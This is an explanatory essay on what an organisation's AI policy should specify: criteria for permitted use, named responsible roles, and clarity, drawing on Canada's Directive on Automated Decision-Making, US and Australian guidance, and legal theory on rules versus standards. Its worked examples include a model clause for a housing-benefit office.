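# What an organisation's AI policy must specify: criteria for use and who is responsible

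## What an organisational AI policy is and what it must answer

An organisational AI policy sets internal rules on whether staff may use artificial intelligence (AI) for a task, how they may use it, and who may do so. The rules can cover chatbots that draft letters, systems that score job applications, and AI agents, which carry out a series of actions, such as booking travel or changing records, with little step-by-step instruction. The Australian Government's *Create an AI policy*, a guidance page with a template, gives a common reason for having such rules, which is that without them teams may each use AI in their own way and create avoidable risks. A policy also determines which uses of AI at work are unauthorised, often called "shadow AI".

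Legislatures and regulators make law, and an organisation cannot amend it. An organisation writes its own AI policy, which binds people because they work there. Where the law puts a duty on the organisation as a whole, the policy can assign the work to particular employees. An example comes from the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), in its guidance on explaining AI-assisted decisions, which are decisions that a person makes or signs off after seeing an AI system's output. According to the ICO's *Policies and procedures*, an organisation that buys an AI system remains the data controller, the party legally responsible for the decisions made with it, and must make sure that the vendor has taken the necessary steps. The organisation decides in its policy which employee checks on the vendor.

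A statement of values is looser than a policy, and a procedure is narrower. "We use AI fairly and openly" expresses an aim but gives a sales assistant no guidance on whether to paste a customer's complaint into a chatbot. According to the ICO, policies set out what the rules are, why they exist and who must follow them, while procedures explain how to carry them out. For example, a policy requires staff to document their choices, and a procedure sets the standard method for doing so. Real documents often mix these things. The Australian Government's template combines principles, expected behaviour, internal rules, roles and approval points, which seems harmless as long as readers can tell aims from instructions.

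### Whether, how and by whom

Suppose a recruiter with 300 applications wants a chatbot to rank them. She must be able to find in the policy whether this is allowed, or the name of someone to ask. This requires a criterion, which is a stated test that decides whether a use is allowed or what checks it needs. "Staff may not use AI to rank or reject applicants" is a criterion. So is "staff may use AI where a mistake would be easy to spot and reverse", though two recruiters might apply it differently. An organisation can also sort uses into risk tiers, which are categories based on the harm an error could do, each with its own approvals and checks. Tidying the wording of an internal memo would be in the lowest tier, and ranking applicants would be near the top. The ICO similarly recommends that the policy documents themselves include more detail where the use of people's data affects them more,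 or where they would expect it less.

If a policy allows AI for a task, it must also specify *how* to use it. An accountant who is allowed to summarise a client's lease with AI still needs to know which tool to use (the firm's licensed one or the free one on her phone), what data she may enter, and what she must check before filing the summary. If the policy only lists approved tools, she may well enter the client's name and rent into an approved tool that should not receive them.

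The question *by whom* covers several roles. Suppose a shop uses an AI system to propose refunds, and it proposes refusing a refund that the shop owes. The user is the clerk who runs the system. The approver is the manager who allowed the shop to use it for refunds. The reviewer must check an AI output before or after it takes effect. She can override it, which means deciding to depart from the output, or escalate it, which means passing the case to someone with more authority or expertise. The accountable owner is the named person who answers for this use of AI, whoever operates it. In a small shop, one person might hold all four roles. If an AI agent pays the refunds itself, there may be no clerk, and the other three roles matter more. The ICO also wants organisations to appoint a policy owner, who monitors and enforces the policy as a whole but need not be the person who answers for refunds.

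The Australian Government's checklist for a finished draft AI policy has six items. Four cover what staff can and cannot use AI for, what data they can put into tools, when they need to oversee AI, and who approves higher-risk uses. The other two concern the policy's upkeep, namely how to report problems and when to review the policy. No item covers who is responsible for a use after approval, although the template has a part on roles and responsibilities where an organisation could add this.

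### Clear, conspicuous and consistent

A policy can address all three questions and still fail to guide anyone. The best-known account of how rules fail is a fable about a king named Rex in *The Morality of Law* (1964), by the American legal philosopher Lon Fuller. As *Declaring Law* (Harmon, 2025) retells it, Rex wants to be a great lawgiver but fails every time, because his laws are by turns incoherent, retroactive, self-contradictory and impossible to obey. Fuller drew eight conditions from these failures. The one-word names below are the philosopher David Luban's, and the examples are invented.

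| Condition | What it requires | How an AI policy could fail it |
|---|---|---|
| Generality | Lawmakers issue general rules | The director settles each request by email and never writes a rule |
| Publicity | Lawmakers publish the rules | Only the legal team can open the folder |
| Clarity | People can understand the rules, which are not too vague | "Use AI appropriately" |
| Consistency | The rules do not contradict one another | The AI policy bans client data in chatbots; the sales handbook recommends a chatbot for client notes |
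| Feasibility | People are able to comply | One reviewer must read 2,000 AI-drafted replies a day |
| Constancy | The rules do not change too fast | The list of approved tools changes weekly |
| Prospectivity | The rules do not reach back in time | A manager disciplines someone for using a tool in March that the firm banned in May |
| Congruence | Officials enforce the rules as written | Senior partners openly use banned tools |

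For an AI policy, "clear" can have a stricter meaning than Fuller's, where a rule is clear if different readers reach the same answer about the same case. An employer can test this in an afternoon by giving five employees the same case and comparing their answers. "Consistent" combines two or three of Fuller's conditions. A consistent rule does not conflict with other instructions, and managers apply it the same way to everyone it covers.

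Fuller held that his eight conditions made up an "internal morality" of law, but his critics thought this claimed too much. The English legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart replied that the conditions were only rules of efficiency, and that instructions for poisoning people could satisfy them just as well. This was a serious challenge to Fuller's moral claim, but an employer does not need to resolve it, because it wants the list mostly for efficiency. Hart's example also shows that a policy could meet all eight conditions and still permit something harmful.

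Fuller's own work presents a more awkward limit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Rule of Law* (2016, current revision) notes that Fuller framed his conditions for enacted general rules, a point often overlooked, and that he recognised other ways of ordering people's conduct, including "managerial direction". Harmon quotes the scholar Kenneth Winston, who explains that legislation sets baselines within which citizens pursue their own ends, whereas managerial direction gives detailed instructions for reaching a superior's ends. An AI policy looks much more like managerial direction. Some of Fuller's conditions still clearly apply, because nobody can follow an instruction that never arrived, makes no sense or is impossible to carry out. The case for equal application is weaker, because a manager may have good reasons to let one team do what another may not. Establishing how uneven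 treatment harms an employer therefore requires evidence rather than an appeal to Fuller.

Making an AI policy public is also a minimal requirement for a workplace. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, laws address both the citizens who must comply and the officials who respond when they do not, and a secret law can still guide the officials. Similarly, the personnel department can cite an AI policy at a disciplinary hearing even if employees never read it, but an unread policy does not help an employee working on a client's file.

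A rule is "conspicuous" if the people it binds see it when and where they need it. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has dealt with a similar problem for decades, because advertisers tend to bury the conditions of an offer in small print. The FTC staff's *.com Disclosures* (2013) states that the ultimate test of a disclosure is whether the information actually reaches consumers. Font size and location matter only as means to that, and the agency has called the requirement "a performance standard, not a font size". In 2014 the FTC gave advertisers four things to check: prominence (whether people can easily read the disclosure), presentation (whether the wording is easy to understand), placement (whether it appears where people look) and proximity (whether it is close to the claim it qualifies).

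The same headings apply easily to an AI policy. A rule against entering client names is prominent if it stands out from the forty other rules in the handbook, and well presented if it avoids legal jargon. It has good placement if it appears on the chatbot's opening screen, and good proximity if it is beside the upload button. The FTC's staff also told advertisers to show disclosures before the shopper adds an item to the cart, to keep necessary disclosures out of the "terms of use", and to monitor how many people click on links to disclosures. An employer could adapt all three practices for its AI rules.

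The FTC's test is worth borrowing for workplace rules, although the FTC wrote it for advertisers addressing consumers and it does not govern how employers publish internal policies. An employee decides whether to paste a document into an AI tool halfway through some other task, much as a shopper decides at the checkout, and training from last spring may not come to mind. The test may still demand more than a workplace needs, because employees, unlike shoppers, have a duty to learn the rules, and their employer can train, quiz and discipline them.

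### Rules and standards

Drafters also have to choose how much to decide in advance. They can write a rule, such as "never enter client names", or a standard that leaves the answer to judgement, such as "use AI responsibly". In *Rules Versus Standards*, the legal economist Kaplow (1992) distinguishes the two by timing, with a rule given its content before people act and a standard given its content afterwards, when someone judges what they did. He found that rules typically cost more to create, while standards tend to cost more to interpret, both for the person deciding how to act and for whoever later judges the act.

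Whether to write a precise rule therefore depends a good deal on how often the decision comes up. Suppose a firm needs 40 hours to work out a precise rule on client data, and that without it employees spend five minutes deciding each case. The rule recovers those 40 hours after 480 cases. In a firm of 200 people who each face the question twice a week, that takes a little over a week. For a question that comes up once a year, the firm would do better to write a standard and let employees use their judgement.

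Kaplow argued that when people can easily work out what a rule means for something they are about to do, their conduct is more likely to reflect that rule than a standard whose content is decided only after they act. But rules fit unusual cases badly. "Never enter client names" forbids an employee from using AI to summarise a client's published press release, which would harm no one, and permits a description so detailed that any competitor could identify the client.

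Length does not determine whether a provision is a rule or a standard. Kaplow (2012), in *General Characteristics of Rules*, treats the level of detail as separate from the timing. "No AI in hiring" is a four-word rule, while a page of factors to weigh before using AI in hiring is still a standard.

### Automation bias

Many policies depend on a reviewer to catch what the rules miss, but reviewers can be subject to automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an automated system, even against contrary evidence. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes its two most common forms: errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the system raised no alert, and errors of commission, in which a person follows incorrect instructions from the system.

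An office that uses AI to screen expense claims could make two kinds of mistake. If the system passes a fraudulent claim, a reviewer who looks only at flagged claims will pay it. If it flags an honest claim as a duplicate, she may reject the claim even though the two receipts in front of her are different. Reading flagged claims more carefully would prevent the second mistake but not the first, which requires checking some of the claims that the system passed.

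Kahn and colleagues describe a case from outside AI, in which a faulty accounting system at the UK Post Office led to the wrongful prosecution for embezzlement of 736 sub-postmasters, who run local branches. Users of the system trusted its figures despite substantial evidence of error, and so accepted the unlikely explanation that hundreds of sub-postmasters had stolen money.

Policy can improve or worsen how people rely on AI. Kahn and colleagues list formal guidance, training, incentives and informal norms among the influences on how much people rely on a system. The US Army and Navy used these to push operators in opposite directions with two similar missile-defence systems, Patriot and Aegis. Distrusting a system that is right can also do harm, so a policy that only told reviewers to be suspicious would not solve the problem.

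### Where opinions divide

People who accept these definitions can still disagree about what a policy must contain. Some want specific written criteria and a named person in each role, because staff need the answer before they act. Others prefer short principles, because they think no list keeps pace with the tools and employers do better to train people's judgement. A third group would build the rules into the software, so that staff cannot open a banned tool or submit a client's name. Sceptics of human review think a reviewer's signature proves very little, and want policies to require evidence that reviewers catch errors.

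Much of this disagreement depends on factual questions. One is whether staff follow AI rules that they can find and understand, since written criteria lose much of their point if they do not. Another is what happens when managers apply the rules unevenly, which affects how much room for judgement a policy can reasonably leave. A third is what reviewers need to apply a policy to a particular case, and whether any employer can realistically supply it. It is also unclear whether naming a responsible person improves decisions or only settles in advance who gets the blame.

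## The case for specific written criteria and named roles

If a policy only asks staff to use AI sensibly, each decision falls to whoever is doing the work, who is probably in a hurry and unaware of what a colleague decided last week. Supporters of specific written criteria want someone more senior to decide in advance, with time to consult a lawyer and consider a range of cases. They also want the policy to name who does what, because staff easily skip a check that is nobody's job.

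Written criteria let staff plan. A team leader who knows that AI may summarise case files but not decide cases can work out how many people she needs, whom to train and whether the licence is worth buying. If permitted use depends on what an auditor will consider sensible next year, she may avoid a useful tool, or build a process around it that she later has to undo.

Criteria also make staff more likely to treat similar cases the same way. Two people who send the same documents to a public office should not be treated differently because one caseworker trusts chatbots and another does not. NIST, the US standards agency, likewise warns in its Playbook, a collection of suggested actions for managing AI risk, that without policies "risk management can be subjective across the organization".

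The third benefit of specific criteria is that breaches are easier to establish. An employee accused of using AI without good sense can honestly reply that it seemed sensible at the time, and her manager then has to argue about what was reasonable. If the rule is "do not enter medical letters", the tool's log will usually show whether she broke it. Specific criteria also protect staff, because someone who carried out the required checks can show that she did, even if the decision turned out badly.

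All three benefits depend on staff following the criteria, and critics add that detailed rules go out of date. Still, the benefits help explain why several governments have written detailed AI rules for their own staff.

### How Canada turns answers into a level

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* is one of the fullest published examples of rules on whether staff may use AI. The Treasury Board is the cabinet committee that manages the federal government's spending and staff, so the directive works much like a very large organisation's AI policy. It covers administrative decisions, meaning official decisions that affect someone's legal rights, privileges or interests. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes the directive as mandatory for federal institutions and suggests that it may extend to AI agents that delegate or transact.

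According to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, the directive covers any system that makes or supports a decision at any point in the process, even if an officer makes the final decision. This matters because most office uses of AI support decisions rather than make them.

The government launched the directive in 2019 and has amended it three times, most recently on 24 June 2025. The Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government* lists stronger accountability for senior officials and better testing and monitoring among the aims of the latest changes. Systems that departments had developed or bought before 24 June 2025 had until 24 June 2026 to comply, according to Etemad (2026) in *SCITUS*.

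The department finds out what the directive requires of a particular system by filling in a questionnaire, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*. The May 2026 version has 65 questions about risk and 41 about the measures the department takes to reduce it. The department completes the questionnaire at the start of the design phase and again before the system goes into use, to check that the answers describe what the team built. It must publish the final results.

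The questions in the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025) are about particular effects. The department states whether the system will make the decision or only support an officer. It then chooses one of four answers on whether the effects are reversible, from "reversible" to "irreversible", and one of four on how long they could last, from brief to perpetual. Other questions cover how far the decision could affect people's rights, health and economic interests, and what could happen to someone whom the system wrongly includes or overlooks. The questionnaire gives housing benefits as an example of social assistance.

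Each answer adds points, up to a maximum of 169: 55 for the section on data, 52 for impact, 22 for the project, 17 for the system, 15 for the algorithm and 8 for the type of decision. The department's percentage of that maximum determines the level, from I to IV.

Suppose a system that assesses benefit claims has a risk score of 90. That is 53% of the maximum, which puts it at Level III. If the department earns at least 80% of the 77 points available on the mitigation questions, it deducts 15% from the risk score. With 62 mitigation points, the risk score falls to 76.5, or 45% of the maximum, and the system drops to Level II. With 61 mitigation points, it stays at Level III.

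The level then determines what the department must do. The table compares the requirements on human involvement and approval in the directive's 2023 text with the changes in the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), a draft that preceded the 2025 amendments. A deputy head is a department's most senior official, and an assistant deputy minister ranks just below.

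| Level and score | Human involvement (2023) | Who approves use (2023) | Proposed in November 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| I, little to no impact (0–25%) | The system may decide without direct human involvement | Nobody | An assistant deputy minister approves; people take part in quality assurance and can override decisions |
| II, moderate impact (26–50%) | As Level I | Nobody | As Level I |
| III, high impact (51–75%) | People intervene at specific points, and a person makes the final decision | The deputy head | People also review outputs for accuracy and appropriateness, and can override them |
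| IV, very high impact (76–100%) | As Level III | The Treasury Board | As Level III |

The 2025 amendments kept the draft's main structure but numbered the requirements differently, so the draft's wording is not a reliable guide to the directive in force. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat confirms that human involvement still rises with the level. The Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* states that from Level II upwards a department must have experts review the system, and must publish the review or a summary, before using it. Some duties apply at every level, including consulting lawyers, monitoring outcomes and giving people a way to challenge decisions.

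Training followed the same pattern in the 2023 text. Level I required none, Level II required documentation, Level III added courses, and Level IV added recurring courses and proof that staff had completed them. The 2024 draft proposed training at every level. It also proposed that departments document each time a person overrode the system and use those records to find problems. An employer could do the same with little extra work, since a reviewer who overrides an output has to write something in the file anyway.

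Before the 2025 amendments, the lowest impact level could impose few requirements. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for a system used in employment-insurance work gives a risk score of 30 and a mitigation score of 29, which earned no deduction. The system was rated Level I, so the department did not need a peer review or have to notify claimants.

### How far the scoring removes judgement

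The Canadian method provides much of what supporters of written criteria promise. A project team can estimate its system's level at the design stage and plan for the approval it will need. Two departments that give the same answers get the same level. If a Level III system runs without the deputy head's approval, anyone who checks can see the breach. Under the 2023 text, the Treasury Board could respond with any measure that Canada's financial administration law allows.

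But people may still answer differently, because "moderate impact" and "high impact" leave room for judgement, and the team that wants the system is likely to be the one choosing between them. The questionnaire asks departments to explain many of these choices, and publication lets outsiders compare them. The criterion is still not fully clear, but it is better than "use AI sensibly" because disagreements are visible.

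The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat tells departments to choose the option with the lowest score when they do not know the answer to a question, which seems a mistake. A team that has not checked whether its training data are biased could score lower than a team that checked and found a problem. Enough unknown answers might keep a project at Level I, where no peer reviewer would see them. An employer that borrows the method should probably give an unknown answer the highest score until someone finds out the answer.

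The weights also mean that a system could score the maximum for both its type of decision and its impact and still have only 60 points, or 36%, which is Level II. To reach Level III it would need about 25 more points from the sections on the project, system, algorithm and data. Most systems that decide about people would pick up some of those points because they use personal information, but a simple system with irreversible effects might get fewer checks than it should have. A short additional rule would prevent this, such as counting any use with irreversible effects as Level III or higher whatever its total.

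NIST describes a different way to measure risk, which multiplies the impact of an error by its likelihood. Suppose a tool misreads a payslip in one claim out of 50, costing the claimant £30, and wrongly leads to a refusal in one claim out of 5,000, costing the claimant £4,000. The expected cost per claim is 60p for the first error and 80p for the second, so the rarer error deserves slightly more attention. The Canadian questionnaire adds points instead of multiplying by likelihood. That loses information, but a team rarely knows a system's error rates before it is in use, and a figure calculated from a guessed rate can look more exact than it is.

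### Criteria that need no score

Many criteria are simpler than a questionnaire. Canada's immigration department, IRCC, uses tools to process routine applications for work permits. According to IRCC's *Automation tools to improve processing for work permit extensions and PGWPs*, the tools can find an applicant eligible, and an officer then checks whether the person may remain in Canada and makes the final decision. If the tools do not approve eligibility, an officer can still approve it after reviewing the application.

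Under this limit, a favourable finding can be automatic, but an application without one goes to a person. It is easy to state and check, and it focuses officers' time on the cases where a mistake would hurt the applicant most. It gives less protection against wrongful approvals, which matter more in a programme that pays out money.

Criteria can also depend on circumstances. In *AI for Military Decision-Making* (2025), Probasco, Toner, Burtell and colleagues at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) advise commanders to set the time, place and context in which their units may use decision-support systems. These systems help commanders interpret information and choose between courses of action. The same reasoning applies to offices, where a list of approved tools would not show when each tool is suitable. A tool that works well on typed English forms may fail on handwritten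 ones, and a use that is safe while a supervisor is on duty may not be safe at night.

For businesses, the Australian government's National Artificial Intelligence Centre lists yes-or-no questions in its *Guidance for AI adoption* (2025), and each "yes" indicates more risk. They include whether the system's output has a legal or significant effect on an individual, and whether any resulting harm would be difficult to contest or put right. The Centre contrasts a tool that suggests reordering stock, where a mistake might delay a delivery, with one that ranks job applicants, where a mistake could deny someone a job. The guidance is voluntary, but a small firm could answer its questions in half an hour, which it could hardly do with Canada's 106 questions.

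In April 2025, the US Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued Memorandum M-25-21, which requires federal executive agencies to apply minimum practices to "high-impact" uses of AI, except in national security systems. A use is high-impact when the AI output serves as a principal basis for a decision with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on people's rights or safety. The minimum practices include testing before deployment, an impact assessment, continuing monitoring, operator training, human oversight and a way for people to appeal.

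The words "principal basis" make the American test narrower than the Canadian one. If a caseworker reads an AI summary along with the original documents, the agency could argue that the summary was not the principal basis for her decision. The Canadian test would still cover the system because it supported the decision. The American test spares agencies some paperwork on minor uses, but it depends on how much weight staff give the output, which they may not know themselves.

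M-25-21 is more useful on exceptions. An agency's chief AI officer may waive a minimum practice for a particular use, but only after determining in writing that compliance would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or would unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer must also track waivers and report them to OMB. This allows for unusual cases without leaving each employee to decide when a rule does not apply. It also produces a list of exceptions, and a long list probably means the rule needs changing.

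### Who does what, and how they check

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework covers roles under its Govern function. The framework is voluntary, and NIST is revising it. NIST warns that unclear responsibilities and chains of command make risk management less effective. Its suggested actions include setting how often someone reviews each system, writing and testing an incident plan, and keeping an inventory of AI systems with a specific person or team in charge of it. It also suggests that people put their contact details on the documents they produce, so that they feel more responsible for the work and colleagues know whom to ask.

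Other parts of Govern call for clear roles, for leaders to answer for decisions about risk, and for organisations to define how people oversee AI. An organisation could follow all of them and still have no rule on, for example, whether a reviewer must read the original document or only the AI's summary of it.

The State of Oregon's *Human in the loop documentation* (2026), a form under the state's Responsible AI Usage Policy, records what a person must review, who may review it and who gives final approval. For a low-risk internal use, the reviewer must scan the output and verify facts that would cause harm if wrong, such as names, dates, amounts, thresholds, citations and conclusions. For repetitive work, such as reading scanned text into a database, checking a sample may be enough. Uses that the state flags as higher-risk need more detailed requirements and concrete safeguards.

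The form includes both duties and options. Logging reviews and auditing the log are required only where "deemed appropriate". In many cases, an existing step, such as sending a document or closing a ticket, counts as proof of review. This avoids extra paperwork, but it proves only that someone completed that step.

Before release, the reviewer should be able to say honestly, "If this is wrong, it's on me." The sentence is easy to remember and may well make some people check more carefully. But it makes the last person to handle the document solely responsible, even though that person may have had no part in choosing the tool or setting the deadline.

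Australia's federal government separates responsibility for its AI policy from responsibility for individual uses of AI. Its *Policy for the responsible use of AI in government* binds most central government bodies. Each agency must designate accountable officials, who answer for how the agency carries out the policy. The version that took effect in December 2025 also requires an accountable owner for each use within the policy's scope. An agency can therefore have one senior official for the policy and a different owner for, say, a tool that sorts incoming mail.

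Similarly, under the 2023 text of Canada's directive, the assistant deputy minister in charge of the programme that uses the system is responsible for meeting the requirements, unless the deputy head names someone else. Responsibility therefore stays with the person who runs the benefit or permit scheme rather than the technology department. This seems right, because that person can change the deadlines, staffing and procedures around the tool.

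Naming more people can make it less clear who decides. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide on Departmental AI Responsibilities* (2026) recommends, but does not require, that a department's chief data officer take a leading role in AI. The guide leaves in place an existing rule that makes the chief information officer responsible for managing technology, information and data. A department that follows both has two senior officers with an interest in every AI system, in addition to the assistant deputy minister who runs the programme. If they disagree about whether to switch a system off, staff need to know whose decision to follow.

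### Rewriting one sentence for a housing-benefit office

In an invented example, a local council that pays housing benefit to people on low incomes has a one-sentence AI policy: "Use AI sensibly and apply human judgement." Three caseworkers all believe they are following it. One uses the council's licensed AI assistant to summarise tenancy agreements, another asks it whether claimants seem honest, and the third avoids it entirely because she fears getting into trouble.

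The council could replace the sentence with this clause.

| Element | Wording |
|---|---|
| Permitted uses | Caseworkers may use the licensed assistant to summarise documents in a claim, to copy rent, income and dates into the claim form, and to draft letters that ask for missing documents. They may do so only while a reviewer is on duty. |
| Forbidden uses | Nobody may use AI to decide a claim, to recommend refusing, reducing or stopping benefit, or to assess whether a claimant is honest. Any use not listed as permitted is forbidden until the accountable owner adds it. She answers requests within five working days. |
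| Data limits | Caseworkers may enter documents from the claim they are working on. They may not enter any document from a doctor, hospital, social worker or refuge. They may not put claim data into any other AI tool. |
| Required checks | Before saving the form, the caseworker compares every copied figure and date with the original document. Before the office refuses, reduces or stops benefit, the reviewer reads the original documents first and any AI summary afterwards. |
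| User | A caseworker who has completed the council's training on the assistant. |
| Reviewer | The senior caseworker named on that day's rota, who must not have worked on the claim. She may override any AI output without asking permission, and notes the reason in the file. |
| Accountable owner | Ruth Penhale, head of housing benefit, or Martin Leigh in her absence. She may allow an exception in writing for up to 30 days. |
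| Escalation route | If the reviewer cannot resolve a conflict between documents the same day, she passes the claim to the appeals officer. If she finds the same AI error in three claims within a week, she tells the accountable owner, who suspends that use until she knows the cause. |
| Review date | 1 June 2027, or earlier if the supplier changes the underlying model. |

The caseworker who avoided the assistant now knows that she may use it to summarise a tenancy agreement, and no auditor can later call her careless merely because she used AI. The condition that a reviewer be on duty applies CSET's idea of limiting a system by time and context. It prevents a caseworker on a late shift from relying on the tool when nobody is available to help with a strange result.

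The list of forbidden uses rules out asking the assistant whether claimants seem honest, as one colleague did. The ban on recommendations closes a gap that a ban on AI decisions alone would leave, because a caseworker might follow the assistant's advice to refuse a claim and sincerely regard the decision as her own. When the supplier adds a new feature, the rule about unlisted uses already requires staff to wait for approval before using it. This delays harmless uses too, but the five-day limit keeps the delay short.

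The data limits depend on who wrote a document, which a caseworker can normally see at a glance. A ban on "sensitive information" would require her to judge every page, and two caseworkers could disagree about a bank statement that shows a payment to a clinic. But the actual limits let caseworkers enter that bank statement into the tool. If the council's privacy officer considers this unacceptable, the council can add bank statements to the list, though caseworkers will then have to type in more figures by hand.

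The checks specify what staff must do to exercise "human judgement". Suppose a payslip shows £412 a week and the assistant enters £412 a month. The claimant's true monthly income is about £1,785, so the office would pay too much and later demand the money back. A caseworker who reads only the finished form could miss the error, because £412 a month is plausible, but comparing the form with the payslip would reveal that the figure is weekly. If each claim has five figures or dates and each comparison takes 20 seconds, an office with 60 claims a day spends an hour and 40 minutes on comparisons, which the council has to include in reviewers' and caseworkers' workloads.

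The reviewer reads the original documents before the summary because, if she starts with the summary, she is likely to look for what it mentions and miss what it leaves out. Automation bias makes such omissions more likely. The clause requires this order only for decisions against the claimant, following the same logic as the Canadian work-permit tools. The only safeguard against overpayments is the caseworker's own comparison.

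Naming the user settles who may use the AI, and excludes a temporary worker who arrived that morning, however sensible she is. Naming the reviewer by rota means that exactly one person has the job each day, and a caseworker can find her name without asking around. The words "without asking permission" let a reviewer override an output she disagrees with after her manager has left, instead of holding up the claim until the next day.

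Naming Ruth Penhale, the head of housing benefit, makes clear who can change the arrangement, which the original sentence left open. She can retrain staff, renegotiate with the supplier or withdraw the tool. The reviewer can correct a claim but can do none of these things. Penhale's power to allow exceptions is a simpler version of the American waiver. If a flood brings in hundreds of emergency claims, she can give written permission for an extra use for a month, and the council will have a record of who allowed it and when it ends.

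The escalation route deals separately with a difficult claim and a faulty tool. An appeals officer can decide which of two tenancy agreements is valid but can do little about an assistant that keeps confusing weeks with months. The threshold of three errors in a week is arbitrary, and the council might reasonably choose two or five. Without a number, though, each reviewer would have to decide for herself when a series of mistakes had become serious, and because the reviewers change daily, each might see only one or two of them. All the reviewers therefore need access to the notes on overrides.

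The review date sets when the council must justify the clause again. The council also needs to review the clause whenever the supplier replaces the model behind the assistant, which can happen overnight, because the error rates observed in March may then be a poor guide to those in April. Its contract must therefore require the supplier to announce such changes. The list of permitted uses may need revising within months, while the ban on AI decisions about a person's benefit could last for years.

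## The case for short principles and trained judgement

Supporters of short principles think a list of permitted uses is the wrong kind of document if it needs revising within months. They would give staff a page of principles, train them to apply it, and accept that two sensible employees will sometimes reach different answers. A firm of surveyors, for instance, might write: "Before work done with AI leaves the office, someone who could have done it themselves must check it. Don't enter anything into an AI tool that you wouldn't tell a stranger, unless we have a contract with the tool's supplier."

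The main argument for short principles is that nobody can foresee every case, so detailed rules forbid some good uses and permit some bad ones. The housing-benefit clause does not list translation, so a caseworker might have to wait five working days before she could use the assistant on a tenancy agreement in Polish. Bad uses that the rules permit are harder to spot. If the surveyors allow AI for "internal notes", one of them can have it write a note on the state of a roof and paste that note into a valuation a week later without breaking the rule.

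### What precision costs

In *The Optimal Precision of Administrative Rules* (1983), the American legal scholar Colin Diver illustrated the problem of how precise to make a rule with the example of when airline pilots must stop flying. The aim is to retire pilots once the risk of keeping them on outweighs the cost of replacing them. A drafter could ban everyone from flying after their sixtieth birthday, ban anyone who poses an "unreasonable risk", or publish tables that combine age, experience, blood pressure, eyesight and other factors. Everyone understands the age limit the same way, but it grounds many safe pilots and may leave some dangerous ones flying. The "unreasonable risk" wording seems closest to the aim, but people will interpret it very differently. The tables may be both objective and accurate, but they take a lot of work to use.

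Diver named three qualities of a rule: transparency (the words mean the same to everyone), congruence (the results match the aim) and accessibility (people can apply the rule without much effort). He thought drafters had to trade them off. If they exempt "reasonably healthy" pilots over 60, the rule becomes vague again. If they add a list of factors to "unreasonable risk", they gain little unless they also define each factor and state its weight. An AI policy that tells staff to "consider the sensitivity of the data, the audience and the stakes" has the same weakness.

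More precision may also replace one kind of mistake with another, because staff misjudge fewer cases but the drafters misjudge more. Whether this is worthwhile depends partly on how often the case comes up. Diver's list of costs includes the harm from wrong answers as well as the costs of writing and interpreting that Kaplow compared. The table combines these costs for the surveyors, using invented figures. They summarise clients' documents 5,000 times a year and prepare evidence for a court case ten times a year. A mistake is either a harmful use that went ahead or a useful one that did not.

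| Yearly cost | Summaries, precise rule | Summaries, principle | Court evidence, precise rule | Court evidence, principle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing it | £1,500 | £100 | £1,500 | £100 |
| Deciding each case | £2,500 (50p each) | £15,000 (£3 each) | £5 (50p each) | £600 (£60 each) |
| Mistakes | £4,000 (4% of cases, £20 each) | £6,000 (6% of cases, £20 each) | £1,500 (30% of cases, £500 each) | £500 (10% of cases, £500 each) |
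| Total | £8,000 | £21,100 | £3,005 | £1,200 |

For summaries, the precise rule is much cheaper than the principle, almost entirely because it saves thinking time. For court evidence, the principle costs less than half as much as the rule, even though each decision requires a conversation with a senior colleague, which costs £60. The rule's error rate for court evidence is 30% because its drafters would have seen so few such cases. Even an error-free rule would cost more than the principle, because writing it costs £1,500.

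Diver also thought that a government agency needs less precision in the internal rules for its own enforcement staff than in its rules for the public. Staff have more in common than the public does, because the agency selects and trains them, and it supervises them more closely. An employer could make the same argument for a short AI policy. However, Diver expected precise rules where people can easily conceal a breach, and he thought that inspectors who work far from their supervisors need detailed written guidance. A surveyor who pastes a client's report into a chatbot on her own phone at home is unsupervised and hard to catch. Diver's reasoning therefore seems to favour principles for work that a senior colleague will see, and precise rules about which data staff may enter into a chatbot.

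### Rules that experts adapt

Researchers on workplace safety have had the same disagreement for longer. *Working to rule, or working safely?* (Hale and Borys, 2013) reviews the literature since 1986 and finds two models of safety rules. In the top-down model, managers impose fixed, comprehensive limits on what workers may do and try to suppress any departure from them. In the bottom-up model, rules are local working patterns that change with the situation. This model treats workers as the experts, and much of their skill is in adapting rules to circumstances the drafters did not foresee.

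Managers who hold different models respond differently to the same event. Suppose a firm requires surveyors to compare each AI summary with the original report, but one surveyor checks the summary's figures against the building's drawings instead. A manager who holds the top-down model reminds her of the rule. One who holds the bottom-up model asks why she did it, and may learn that the drawings reveal errors that appear in both the summary and the report. In a companion paper, Hale and Borys proposed a way of managing rules that draws on both models and centres on monitoring and adapting the rules.

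Hale, Borys and Adams, in *Safety regulation*, sort rules by how much freedom they leave. A goal states only the result to achieve, such as "clients can rely on every figure we send". A risk-management process rule sets out how to arrive at the right behaviour, for example by requiring staff to write down what could go wrong before they use AI for a new kind of work. An action rule prescribes the behaviour itself, such as "compare every figure with the source". According to Hale and colleagues, rule-makers who rely on action rules need more of them, face more exceptions and have to revise them more often. These rule-makers also tend to add a rule after a serious accident that no existing rule covered.

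When an organisation replaces action rules with goals, someone must still decide what to do. If managers do not, the staff who face the risk must, and Hale and colleagues say this requires time, motivation, competence and authority. A trainee surveyor with forty reports due by Friday may be motivated but lack the other three. Hale and colleagues, writing mainly about how governments regulate companies, also report that small businesses usually want clear and simple rules because interpreting flexible ones takes time and resources. Small teams inside a large organisation may well feel the same.

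In *Learning from failures in complex systems*, Denyer and Pilbeam drew on the views of 30 UK safety experts. They concluded that focusing too much on rule-based practices helps with implementation but may limit how broad and effective a change is.

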